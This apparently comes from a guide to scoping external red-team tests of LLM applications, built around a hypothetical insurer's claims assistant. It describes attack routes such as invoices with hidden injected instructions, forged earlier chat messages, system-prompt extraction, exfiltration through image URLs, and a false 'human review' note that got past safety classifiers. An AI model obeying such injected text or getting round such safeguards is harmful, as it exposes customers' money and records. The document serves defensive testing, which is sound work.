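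The level mainly indicates how much work it will take to find out where untrusted text can go. A high level does not by itself mean high risk. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools. If no tool can perform a sensitive or physical action, the main danger from manipulation is misinformation, however complicated the workflow. A sensitive tool in a level 1 system may be fairly safe if the designers can keep untrusted text away from it.

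*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from tools. It gives the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous but able to do very little. The paper's scale has five levels, named after the user's role. As autonomy increases, the user goes from an operator who directs everything to a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

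The scale fits customer-facing products awkwardly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request. For the claims assistant, that is the customer. An assistant that asks the customer to approve each refund would rank as less autonomous than one that pays without asking, yet the customer's approval does nothing to protect the insurer from a dishonest customer. A provider using the scale should also ask whether anyone who would lose from a bad action has to approve it.

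The scales also use the same numbers for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. On one, level 3 means that a person and an AI collaborate as equals. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it means that the agent leads and consults the user, while on NVIDIA's it means full autonomy. If a questionnaire asks for "autonomy level (1–5)" without naming a scale, nobody can compare the answers. It is safer to ask what the application can do without a person's approval, and who gives that approval.

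### When the application is too simple

An application is too simple for an external red team when its inventory contains almost nothing that an attacker would want. Eurostar's public chatbot shows what a test of such a product can yield. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners found several weaknesses in it without a commission from Eurostar, and that the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data. The blogger mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, went through the four published findings and argued that most of them were not vulnerabilities:

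- The server checked only the newest message, so the testers could edit earlier ones to get around the filter. With no tools behind the filter, they gained nothing but different text.
- The testers extracted the system prompt. Some AI companies publish theirs, and this one exposed no other user's data.
- The chat window rendered HTML that the model wrote. The testers showed only that they could run code in their own browser.
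- The server accepted made-up conversation numbers such as "1". The testers did not show that they could open anyone else's conversation.

mldangelo regards the HTML fault as a real bug of low severity and the rest as advice on good engineering. Refunds, changed bookings or other customers' details would have made the findings serious. The same faults in the insurer's claims assistant would be much worse. A customer could insert a false earlier message in which a handler approves a payment. HTML hidden in a summary might run on the handler's screen, with the handler's permissions. A guessed conversation number might open another person's medical letter.

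The argument has a gap, though, because Pen Test Partners did not have Eurostar's permission to try opening other people's conversations. The lack of proof therefore doesn't show whether the flaw existed. Testers with permission could have checked quickly using two browsers. A single question like this can be worth an outsider's time even for a plain chatbot, but it does not justify a full engagement.

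OWASP is more worried about simple systems. Its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) classes chatbots and retrieval applications as simple, and tool-calling agents and groups of agents as advanced. According to Help Net Security's account, most company deployments are still simple but carry serious risk. They leak sensitive data through conversation history, retrieval or weak access controls, and employees trust and act on false answers.

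This is persuasive for many products in the category, which includes assistants for personnel departments and search tools connected to internal documents. An assistant that can read salary files could expose sensitive data even if it has no tools. The argument is much less persuasive for a bot that reads only public pages. usd finds the split too coarse because a supposedly simple chatbot may process sensitive data, connect to internal APIs or trigger actions. Some "simple" systems therefore need outside testers and others do not, and the inventory is a better guide than the split to which ones do.

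For the insurer's information bot, the client's own tests are probably enough. Wrong answers are a bigger worry than theft, because a customer who is wrongly told that a policy covers flooding may sue. Finding such answers takes knowledge of the policies more than skill in attacking software. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of Singapore's media-development authority, describes a trial on a public road-safety chatbot. A testing firm used a language model to generate representative questions from the document the chatbot was based on. The insurer's staff could do the same with the help pages.

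Before the insurer leaves testing the bot to its own staff, somebody should check the code and settings to confirm that the bot's service account can open only public pages, that the web page does not run code contained in replies, and that one visitor cannot load another's conversation. Lenovo's chatbot was also a customer-service bot, and checking how it displayed replies might have been more useful than trying many jailbreak prompts.

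### When the application is too large

Large systems present the opposite difficulty. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from the AI Verify Foundation, reports that participants in the foundation's pilot found it harder to know which tests to run than to run them, partly because the range of risks was so broad and changed so quickly.

A provider can roughly estimate the size of a test by counting routes, which is the number of inputs an attacker might control multiplied by the number of outcomes that would hurt the client. The claims assistant has two such inputs, chat messages and uploaded documents. It has four such outcomes, making eight routes: a wrongful refund, disclosure of another customer's record, code running on a handler's screen, and a false fraud score. If the insurer also lets the assistant read incoming e-mail and change customers' bank details, there are three inputs and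 five outcomes, or fifteen routes. Some routes may be impossible, and some will take far longer to test than others, but the count shows that two small features can nearly double the work.

devansh recommends an exhaustive scope that covers the model, data pipelines, integrations and infrastructure, and expects the document to run to ten or twenty pages. An exhaustive list is useful for the inventory. As a list of things to attack on a fixed budget, it spreads the testers so thinly that they may finish nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance article suggests asking what the worst outcome would be for this particular product, which gives the client a way to choose. The insurer might fear disclosure of medical letters more than losses of $500, in which case the testers should start with document access.

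If too many important routes remain, the client should split the work. SRLabs offers separate assessments of an AI feature the client has shipped, the agents it runs internally, and a model it is considering adopting. An insurer that wants all three needs different testers, environments and permissions for each, and gains little from combining them in one contract.

Dividing a system between red teams can hide flaws that span its components. Suppose one team tests the claims assistant and another tests the fraud-scoring agent. Hidden text in an invoice could pass through the assistant's summary into the fraud agent and lower the score, but each team might assume the other was testing that route. Components that exchange text should stay in one engagement where possible. If the client has to divide them, the team testing the fraud agent should assume that an attacker controls the summary.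 It can then test the rest of the route without waiting for the first team.

### When the application is still changing

A red-team report may be of little use once the application has changed. devansh describes clients who fine-tune a model weekly, add plugins monthly and update retrieved documents daily, yet buy one test before launch. An application that leaks no personal data with one set of documents may do so when somebody adds another.

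Different changes affect different findings. A new model version may alter how often a particular injection works, as the contests in the previous section suggest, but a payment service that accepts whatever customer number the model supplies will remain vulnerable until developers change the service itself. Findings about permissions tend to last longer than findings about wording, so a client with a fast-changing product should spend more of its budget on testing permissions. Adding a tool does not invalidate earlier findings, but it creates attack routes that nobody has tested.

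The provider should ask the developers what they expect to change before launch and in the months after it. New help articles or a different tone of voice need not delay the test. But if the developers have not decided whose permissions the refund tool will use, the client should wait, because a full test would examine a design that may change.

Published advice differs on how early to begin testing. The Singapore pilot accepted only applications that were live or intended to go live, and excluded proofs of concept. Of its 17 applications, nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. The successor programme, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), also excludes anything "purely experimental". In contrast, the market-research firm Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* recommends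 testing both before and after a system is complete, on the grounds that attacks on prototypes uncover critical problems and build support inside the company. Forrester concedes that breaking a proof of concept might not give a full picture of the risk.

The two positions disagree only about experiments that may never reach a user, because "intended to go live" allows a test well before launch. The foundation had its own reason to exclude those experiments, since it wanted to learn how organisations test real products and they would have taught it little about that. Its rule is a sensible way to allocate a programme's limited places, but it is not evidence that early testing fails.

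Forrester's argument is sound for design faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* likewise argues for learning before deployment how a system could fail, and for examining both the product and the development process and incentives around it. If the insurer's first diagram shows the model choosing which customer to pay, a reviewer can object before anyone has written the code. Forrester's argument about internal support is weaker, because a security team that needs a startling demonstration to win a budget can usually jailbreak its own prototype in an afternoon. Paying a provider to do this would use some of that budget.

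The kind of work can change as the product matures. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a commercial service that models possible attacks during design, evaluates models and data pipelines during development, and attacks the system only after deployment. That last step seems too late for a product that moves money. The insurer could buy a short design review while the claims assistant is a prototype, then have testers attack a staging copy once the tools, roles and refund limit are final but before customers can use it. If it abandons the product before the attack, it will have paid only for the review.

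## Settling what testers can see, touch and lawfully attack

Testers can make only limited use of a staging copy of the claims assistant if all they have is its web address. The insurer may be reluctant to share some of the other things they need, and parts of the system belong to companies that have not agreed to an attack.

### Levels of access

In black-box testing, testers get an account and see the application's replies, as a user would. Grey-box testing adds some inside information, such as the system prompt, a list of tools, or traces (records of the steps inside the application, including retrieved text and tool calls). White-box testing adds the rest, including source code and configuration.

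AI researchers use the terms "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the ability to train it further. It classes source code and documentation as "outside-the-box" access. An insurer that rents its model through an API cannot offer white-box access in this sense, because the supplier keeps the weights. The definition in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, suits applications better. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts, retrieval stores and tool-call traces.

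A contract that promises only "grey-box access" could therefore mean several things. It is safer to list the items.

### What testers lose without each item

Testers need an account for every role, and two accounts wherever people in the same role must not see each other's data. For the claims assistant, that means two policyholders, a claims handler and an administrator. With only one policyholder account, a tester cannot safely show that one customer can open another's medical letter, because the only other letters would belong to real customers. In *AI Penetration Testing*, a setup guide for an automated test sold by the security firm Intruder, Haigh recommends accounts for every access level and for different customers. Intruder uses about a dozen accounts to test its own platform. Haigh also warns that a CAPTCHA can stop a testing agent at the login page before the site checks the password.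 The client can switch it off in staging.

The staging environment lets testers complete an attack that they would have to abandon on the live product. Intruder's agent may delete data, trigger notifications or set off other companies' services to prove a flaw, so Haigh advises against running it in production. The customers in the staging copy can be fictional, but the permission checks, tools, prompts, filters and display settings should match the live product. If the insurer's copy has a dummy payment service that approves everything, testers will report wrongful refunds that the real service would refuse. If the copy shows plain text where the live chat window loads images, they will miss an attack that steals policy numbers through an image URL.

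Some clients withhold the system prompt as confidential. Testers can often extract it anyway, as they did from Eurostar's chatbot, so withholding it mainly wastes time. The prompt is useful because it shows which rules the developers rely on the model to enforce. If it contains a rule against refunding more than $500, the tester next checks whether the payment service enforces the same limit. A client that wants to know how easily outsiders can extract the prompt can let the testers try for half a day and then hand it over.

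Source code helps with the same check and also reveals functions missing from the menus. In the business-logic study by Yang and colleagues, agents that could read the code succeeded more often. A client that won't share a whole repository can share the tool definitions and the code that checks whether each call is allowed.

Traces matter most when an attack fails. Suppose testers upload an invoice with instructions hidden in white text, and no refund follows. The document reader may have dropped the text, the model may have ignored it, a filter may have caught it, or the payment service may have rejected the call. All four look the same from the chat window, but only the payment service's rejection is a control the insurer can count on after the next model update. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that a black-box tester of a model cannot study its input and output filters separately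 from the rest of the system.

Testers need permission to plant documents in order to test indirect injection. Indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct ones in the 2025 Gray Swan contest, so a test confined to the chat box would miss the more effective method. Any policyholder can upload an invoice, but the claims assistant may also read claim notes or help articles that only staff can add. The permission should cover each source that an outsider could influence. If testers put a unique string in every planted file, the client can find and remove the files afterwards.

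Rate limits cap how quickly an account can send messages. The claims assistant has eight routes from an attacker's input to a harmful outcome. If testers start with 20 attacks on each route and revise each one up to 64 times, they could send as many as 10,240 messages. That would take 34 hours of continuous running at five messages a minute, but less than three hours at 60. The client can raise its own limits in staging, but it has to ask the model supplier to raise the supplier's. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers to circumvent rate limits, so testers can't spread the traffic over several accounts to get around them.

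Finally, the model version, system prompt and retrieved documents should stay fixed throughout the test, for the same reason that the model version matters at the retest. If the supplier doesn't offer a fixed version, testers can record whatever version information it returns and rerun a few standard attacks each morning. A sudden change in the results suggests that something in the system has changed.

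### Realism and findings per day

Clients who prefer black-box testing usually argue that real attackers get no inside help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers some support for this. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the auditor queries the actual system and so sees how it would behave in practice.

A successful black-box attack is convincing, but a failed one is weak evidence that real attackers would also fail, because they have advantages that a ten-day test leaves out. They may work for months or know a former claims handler. Giving testers the information that such an attacker would eventually acquire makes up for some of the missing time.

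| Access to the application | Realism | Use of a fixed number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Close to a stranger with an ordinary account and little time | Testers spend many hours learning what the application can do |
| Grey-box | Close to a patient attacker, or one with help from staff | Testers can go straight to the sensitive tools and see why attacks fail |
| White-box | Close to a developer or someone who has stolen the code | Testers can find faults by reading, but need time to read |

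None of the works cited here counts findings per day at each level of access, so this example is invented. In a ten-day test, a black-box team might need four days to work out the tools and roles, while a grey-box team could read about them in one. The grey-box team would then have nine days for attacks instead of six. This advantage would almost disappear on the insurer's information bot, which has no tools to discover.

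The client can get most of both benefits by separating what the testers know from what the final attack uses. Testers use the code and traces to find a flaw, then reproduce it from an ordinary policyholder account. The report should record what an attacker would have to know. Pure black-box work is still the better choice if the insurer wants to learn whether its security staff would notice an attack. In that case, the insurer should not warn them.

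### Evidence that deeper access finds more

In 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than send prompts and read replies. Casper and colleagues argued that year that such tests can prove a flaw exists but cannot show that none remains, because nobody can try every input. The results also depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure instead of guessing. Code, documentation and the developer's own test results help an auditor design tests faster and avoid repeating old ones.

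The argument for giving testers access to weights is weaker for language models than for image models. Attacks on language models are harder to calculate because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and the paper acknowledges that some of the most effective attacks came from people writing prompts. The argument for sharing code and documentation doesn't have this weakness.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to models is often limited to a black-box API and depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three levels. It describes black-box access as suitable for minor updates. For models with significant jumps in capability, it recommends grey-box access, which allows a more targeted search for vulnerabilities.

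Anthropic gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), extensive access to test its classifiers, which are filters meant to catch jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. They also received versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack against the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. They found that a false note claiming human review had taken place could get a harmful exchange past the classifiers. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concludes that deeper access led to more sophisticated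 discoveries, and that the documents saved testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses".

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse with access to unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected defences and the system that bans abusive accounts. The team produced more than a dozen detailed reports, including some on configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers lack these advantages and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. By the end, developing a successful attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker while they were developing it.

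CAISI, the American team, ran something closer to an application test on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the team understand the architecture, and it later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, it could control the computer systems the agent used during the session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

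The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the in-depth access "necessary" for the work. But all three accounts come from participants who were pleased with the arrangement, and nobody gave an equally skilled team less access for comparison. The institutes also had specialist staff and months of repeated rounds, which may explain much of their success. The source-code comparison by Yang and colleagues is better controlled, but it measured AI agents, not people.

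Some of this access has no equivalent in an application test. The insurer cannot supply a version of a rented model without its safety training or show testers the supplier's internal scores, but it can switch off its own filters in staging, show testers the filters' decisions, provide a diagram and arrange weekly talks with the developers. The British team also had a different goal. It wanted jailbreaks that would work on any question about biological weapons, whereas the insurer's worst losses would come through payments and records. Studying the weights won't reveal that a payment service relies on the wrong customer number. The evidence from model testing is therefore a fair argument for giving application testers diagrams, traces and control of the filters, but it gives a client little reason to seek access to weights.

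### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Ordinary companies rarely offer the access that the two institutes had. The best public record of what they do offer comes from a pilot that AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency ran between February and May 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, and the applications included a hospital tool that summarised medical reports, an airport's chatbot and a bank's e-mail generator. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served outsiders. Only three used a model to direct an agent's work.

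The pilot had these ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one LLM or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound).
- It had to be live or intended to go live.
- The work had to be technical testing, as opposed to a check that the company had followed its procedures.
- The tests had to cover the application and not only the model underneath.
- An outside organisation had to do the testing.

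Most of the testing concerned accuracy. The foundation's chart lists inaccuracy as a priority risk for 15 applications, security for three and improper disclosure of data for three. Testers used red-teaming in seven cases. In one, the firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose trade secrets and its system prompt. In another, PRISM Eval used an automated tool to send the airport chatbot thousands of attacks across six kinds of unsafe content. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to arrange outside tests than about what attacks find.

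Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined client and tester staff time, or about 6 to 13 eight-hour person-days, over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. Participants spent so much time deciding what to test that they had little left for running the tests, and most firms ran only a few hundred cases. With 300 independent cases, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, but only a 3% chance if it occurs 0.01% of the time.

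In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That is too low, because the chance of missing the failure in 10,000 independent tries is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 0.01% takes about 92,000 tries. The corrected figure strengthens Mohiuddin's conclusion that blind repetition is impractical.

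Participants reported these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Applications affected, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating suitable test data | 13 |
| API access, speed and capacity | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security limits | 5 |
| No detailed traces from inside the application | 4 |
| Access to subject experts | 4 |
| Getting repeatable results | 3 |

The first obstacle is probably smaller for a red team, which writes its own attacks, but it remains. A staging copy of the claims assistant with no policies, old claims or plausible invoices gives testers nothing to steal. According to AI Verify Foundation, confidentiality restricted access to system prompts and sometimes to the application itself, as well as to data. Ten testing firms used their own platforms, which were hard to install inside a client's network in the time available. They did not need to install them when the application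 had an external API or the client could send out anonymised traces. In at least two cases, the client gave the testers access to a staging environment.

Two cases show what testers gain from seeing inside an application. At Changi General Hospital, the tester Softserve first compared the application's final recommendations with an expert's. It then separately checked the facts the model had extracted from each report, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline, so that it could tell which step had gone wrong. The testing firm Advai refined its attacks on Checkmate, a fact-checking service, once it knew how the agent passed work from one step to the next.

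The AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot cannot show whether firms with traces found more faults than firms without them. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026 (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). Engagements there can last up to three months, but clients still have to build their own testing environment because the programme does not supply one.

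### What the client can authorise

A client can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The insurer controls its web page, system prompt, document index, refund code and test accounts. It does not control the supplier's model, the cloud company's shared systems, an outside payment processor or a garage's website. In the invoice attack, the stolen policy number goes to the garage's server, so testers should send it to their own server instead.

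Permission to attack the model is harder to settle, and every injection passes through it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products without its prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The policy allows security testing with the system owner's permission, but only in a separate section on breaking into computers and networks. An injection that makes the claims assistant pay a false claim arguably bypasses the insurer's rules and not Anthropic's, while a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions plainly bypasses Anthropic's. Because the policy mentions prompt injection by name, the client should ask Anthropic for written authorisation rather than rely on this distinction.

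OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The page does not define "unsolicited", so it is unclear whether the client's invitation is enough or OpenAI must give one. OpenAI permits model evaluation and product development, and its developer pages recommend an open-source red-teaming tool, so it presumably accepts that customers will attack their own applications. But the ban on circumventing safeguards may still cover jailbreak tests. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to its policies, and a client could ask for one.

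If the answer does not arrive in time, testers can often substitute a harmless goal. They can show that an injection works by getting the assistant to print an agreed code word, or to call the refund tool on a fictional claim, without asking the model for anything dangerous. The supplier's filters will behave differently on dangerous requests, so these tests don't measure how well the filters would block them. A harmless goal also doesn't resolve the contract question if the supplier prohibits the technique itself.

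Providers that use a commercial model to help with attacks need permission for that as well. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a provider that wants looser safeguards on Claude for penetration testing applies for "Red Team Access", then separately for approval to work for customers. Anthropic aims to process the first application in two weeks and the second in about one, but the first currently takes longer. Under the usual approval, the client receives only finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. The client should ask on the first call whether the provider already has both approvals.

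### Cloud hosts

Cloud companies have more experience with security tests than model suppliers, and their rules are clearer. Microsoft does not require advance approval for tests of a customer's own resources on Azure, its cloud service. An outside tester needs explicit written authorisation from the resource owner, and Microsoft will not give it on the owner's behalf. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourage attempts to bypass an AI system's boundaries, including restrictions in the system prompt. They prohibit extracting model weights or training data, reading other people's data, and running automated tests that generate heavy traffic. A plan to send 10,000 messages in an afternoon needs checking against the traffic rule.

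AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page similarly lets customers test their own infrastructure without approval, but only on listed services. Guidance quoted on AWS re:Post, the company's customer forum, rules out tests of AWS services themselves. AWS bars customers from penetration testing some hosted products altogether, including Amazon Connect, its contact-centre service. An insurer that runs its chat through Connect would therefore have to test its own code separately. Rules can also vary by region. Azure China asks customers to get approval from customer support and give at least seven days' notice.

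Permission from the cloud host doesn't replace permission from the model supplier. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider, so an insurer that uses Claude on Azure has to follow both companies' rules, even where Microsoft's are more permissive.

A permitted test can still trigger the host's abuse detection. Microsoft may interrupt a valid test, and advises customers to keep their authorisation documents ready in case one is flagged. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how Bedrock, which hosts several suppliers' models, looks for breaches of AWS's rules and the suppliers' own. AWS sends its questions to the e-mail address on the customer's account and may suspend access if nobody answers, so somebody at the client should watch that mailbox during the test. If staging and the live product share an account, a suspension could take the live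 product down too, so the client should give staging its own account and tell the host what it is for.

### Computer-misuse law and personal data

Testing without permission can be a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers knowingly unauthorised access to programs or data, and treats access as unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access without authorisation and access that exceeds it. Signed permission from the insurer therefore protects testers on the insurer's systems, but not if they use a stolen password to enter the payment processor's. The document should name the systems, the testers and the dates, and someone with authority over those systems has to sign it. Breaking a model supplier's usage policy is usually a contract matter, and the likely penalty is a suspended account.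 Laws differ between countries, so a test that crosses borders needs a lawyer's advice.

Handling personal data creates legal duties even when the attack is lawful. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider that handles personal data on the client's behalf normally needs a written data-processing contract, and health information has extra protection. If a test exposes real customers' records to the wrong people, the client may have 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator. The client can avoid most of these problems by filling the staging environment with fictional customers instead of a copy of the live database, which carries all the same duties and is less secure there.

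Data can also leave through the testing tools. Haigh discloses that Intruder sends the client's source code to Anthropic's API, where it may remain for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and attack prompts are the kind of traffic its filters flag. A real medical letter pasted into a test could therefore remain on another company's servers after the engagement ends.

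The rules of engagement should cover what testers find by accident. If they come across a real customer's record, they should stop, keep only enough evidence to prove the flaw, and tell the client's named contact. Opening more records to show the scale would greatly increase the harm without adding much to the finding.

### The minimum-access checklist

The provider should try every item before the paid days begin. Intruder's service, for example, checks that it can read the code and log in before the main test starts, so a wrong password doesn't waste test time. An item that arrives late may force a change of scope.

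| Item | Minimum | Fallback if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written permission | Names the systems, testers and dates | None. Testing should not start |
| Supplier's and host's consent | Terms checked, with written answers on doubtful points | Leave out the attacks or services in doubt and test the client's own code around them |
| Accounts | Two customers and one of every other role | The client's staff operate the missing account on a call while testers direct them |
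| Staging environment | Same permission checks, tools, prompt, filters and display as the live product | Test the live product with test accounts, backups, tiny payments and no destructive steps |
| Test records | Fictional policies, claims and invoices | The provider generates them and a claims handler corrects a sample |
| System prompt | The current text | Developers list every rule that only the model enforces |
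| Source code | Tool definitions and permission checks | A developer goes through the relevant code on a shared screen |
| Traces | Retrieved text, tool calls and filter decisions for each attempt | A developer pulls the logs daily, and testers check the database for changes |
| Planted documents | Every source that an outsider could influence | The client's staff add the testers' files and remove them afterwards |
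| Rate limits | High enough for the planned number of attempts | Test fewer routes with more attempts on each, and run overnight |
| Model version | Fixed until the test ends | Record the version and date, and rerun standard attacks every day |

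## Checking that the client can decide and act

Someone at the insurer has to approve every item on the access checklist. When the report arrives, someone also has to fix each flaw in the claims assistant or decide to accept it. The person who arranges the first call often can't approve access or make decisions about flaws, so the provider should find out who can before it quotes a price.

### Six roles and the decision each must make

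The client needs people in six roles, and each must be able to make one kind of decision without asking for permission:

- The sponsor controls the money, including money for repairs and a retest.
- The system owner can change the application, delay its release and accept the risk that remains.
- The engineering contact can give testers access and assign developers to fixes.
- The legal or privacy officer can permit the attacks and the handling of personal data. cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, an individual tester's handbook, advises providers to get authorisation from people with the legal power to give it, which may rule out a project manager.
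- The subject expert can say what counts as harm.
- The halting contact can stop the testing, and answers the phone whenever tests are running.

Published guidance differs on who makes the release decision. The Japan AI Safety Institute makes the product's manager responsible for the repair plan and for handling the test's effect on the release schedule, with senior management in charge of the overall exercise. HackerOne's *Security for AI* assumes that heads of security are responsible for sign-off. Either arrangement can work, but under HackerOne's, the provider should check that the head of security can in practice hold back a launch that the product team wants.

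In the Japanese guide, the testers report their results, but the product manager writes the final report and presents it to management if necessary. This is a weakness because the manager, who knows the business impact better than the testers do, also has a reason to play down findings that could delay the launch. The sponsor should therefore receive the testers' own report as well.

Testers and clients both tend to overlook subject experts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse sets of attack prompts. None had worked with a specialist from outside computing on red teaming, although one said it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Others could not decide whether a model that supplied song lyrics had broken copyright, or whether a prompt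 about smoking cannabis was harmful when the law differs between countries. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, so commercial testers may consult experts more often. The interviews covered how people design and judge attacks, and offer little evidence on what clients do with the results.

At the insurer, the expert would be an experienced claims handler. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a claim "looks fine" before anyone has approved it. A tester might not record this, but a handler knows that the customer may then pay for repairs. The client should book the handler's hours early, since several participants in the Singapore pilot struggled to get time from experts.

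An expert in the subject can still misjudge the customers. In *Organization Matters*, an engineer on a therapy chatbot says that psychologists helped guide the AI's training, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the chatbot gave them standard psychological questionnaires, and the team had to shorten them. An employee who handles customer complaints could have warned the team.

The halting contact needs to be reachable by phone and have clear limits for when to stop the test. The Japanese guide recommends agreeing on the stopping criteria before the test begins and preparing for a real attack during the test. If an automated attack starts e-mailing real garages at two in the morning, the contact should be able to stop it without first reaching a director.

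Managers can also misuse the power to stop a test. One outsourced tester in *Organization Matters* described attacking a weather-forecasting product. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. The team then got into the back end and paused the weather sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the fault. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A halting contact should be free to stop a test first and explain later, but the explanation should reach the sponsor in writing the same day. Having to put the reason in writing should discourage managers from stopping a test because it is working.

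### When one person holds several roles

One person can fill more than one of the six roles. At an eight-person company that sells a booking assistant to dentists, for example, the founder can be both sponsor and system owner. The lead developer can be the engineering contact and the halting contact, with the founder as deputy at night. An outside lawyer can read the supplier's terms and the permission letter in a couple of hours. A receptionist at one of the dental practices can say which booking errors would leave a patient in pain over a weekend.

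The founder of such a company can delay a launch in one conversation. But nobody can overrule the founder, who may be short of money and has probably promised customers a date. Before testing starts, the founder can take the simple precaution of writing down which results would delay the launch and giving the provider a copy.

The developer who wrote the refund code should not be the one to accept its remaining risk. Where the GDPR requires a company to appoint a data protection officer, that officer can't also decide how the product uses personal data, because the law forbids the conflict of interest.

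The lead developer is also likely to become a bottleneck, because they will be answering testers' questions, reading the findings and making the repairs. *No Silver Bullet* (2025) reports on interviews and a workshop with people from small and medium-sized Danish firms. Cost and time kept firms from buying penetration tests, and participants said that getting the feedback into their teams was complex and slow. They also said that whoever receives the report needs to understand what the testers were trying to do and how. A small client may benefit more from an hour-long call about the findings than from another ten pages of report.

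### Questions for the first call

A client can fill all six roles on paper and still be unable to act. Asking about particular events reveals this better than asking about job titles. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, red teaming began as an exercise within a formal process for approving projects, so its results went to people who could still reject the project. The first question below checks whether the client has someone with that power.

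| Question | An answer that reassures | An answer that warns |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delay the release if we find a critical flaw? | A name, and an occasion when that person did delay one | "We'd escalate it." |
| Who could switch off the refund tool tonight? | A name, and a setting that already exists | "That would need a new release." |
| Which developers will be free in the two weeks after the report? | Names and dates | "It depends what you find." |
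| What happened to the last serious flaw that somebody reported? | The date of the report, the date of the repair and how someone checked it | A long account of why it wasn't really serious |
| If the weakness is in the supplier's model, what will you change? | A lower refund limit, or no refund tool | "We'd wait for the next version." |
| Who decides whether a wrong answer harmed a customer? | A claims handler with hours set aside | "You're the experts." |
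| Who sees our report before the sponsor does? | "Nobody. Send it to both of us." | "We usually tidy it up first." |

If the contact can't name who could stop a launch, that doesn't prove much, because they may be new or may never have had a reason to ask. The provider can send the questions in writing and allow a few days for a reply. If the contact still can't name anyone, the client probably has nobody who can make that decision.

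The question about the supplier's model is worth asking even when everything else sounds good, because many clients will have planned to fix their own code but not considered what to do about a weakness they can't fix.

### Which published readiness signs apply

*Am I Prepared for a Red Team Engagement?*, a checklist from the security firm Bishop Fox, is for a different kind of test, in which a simulated intruder tries to get past a company's defenders. Clients may find it when searching for advice on red teaming, and a client that applied all of it to a chatbot could needlessly wait years to start testing.

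| Bishop Fox's sign of readiness | For a test of an LLM application | For a test of the company's defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Central logs that staff can search | Needed for the application itself, as traces | Needed across the whole company |
| Alerts for common attack techniques | Optional, unless the client wants to know whether it would notice an attack | Needed |
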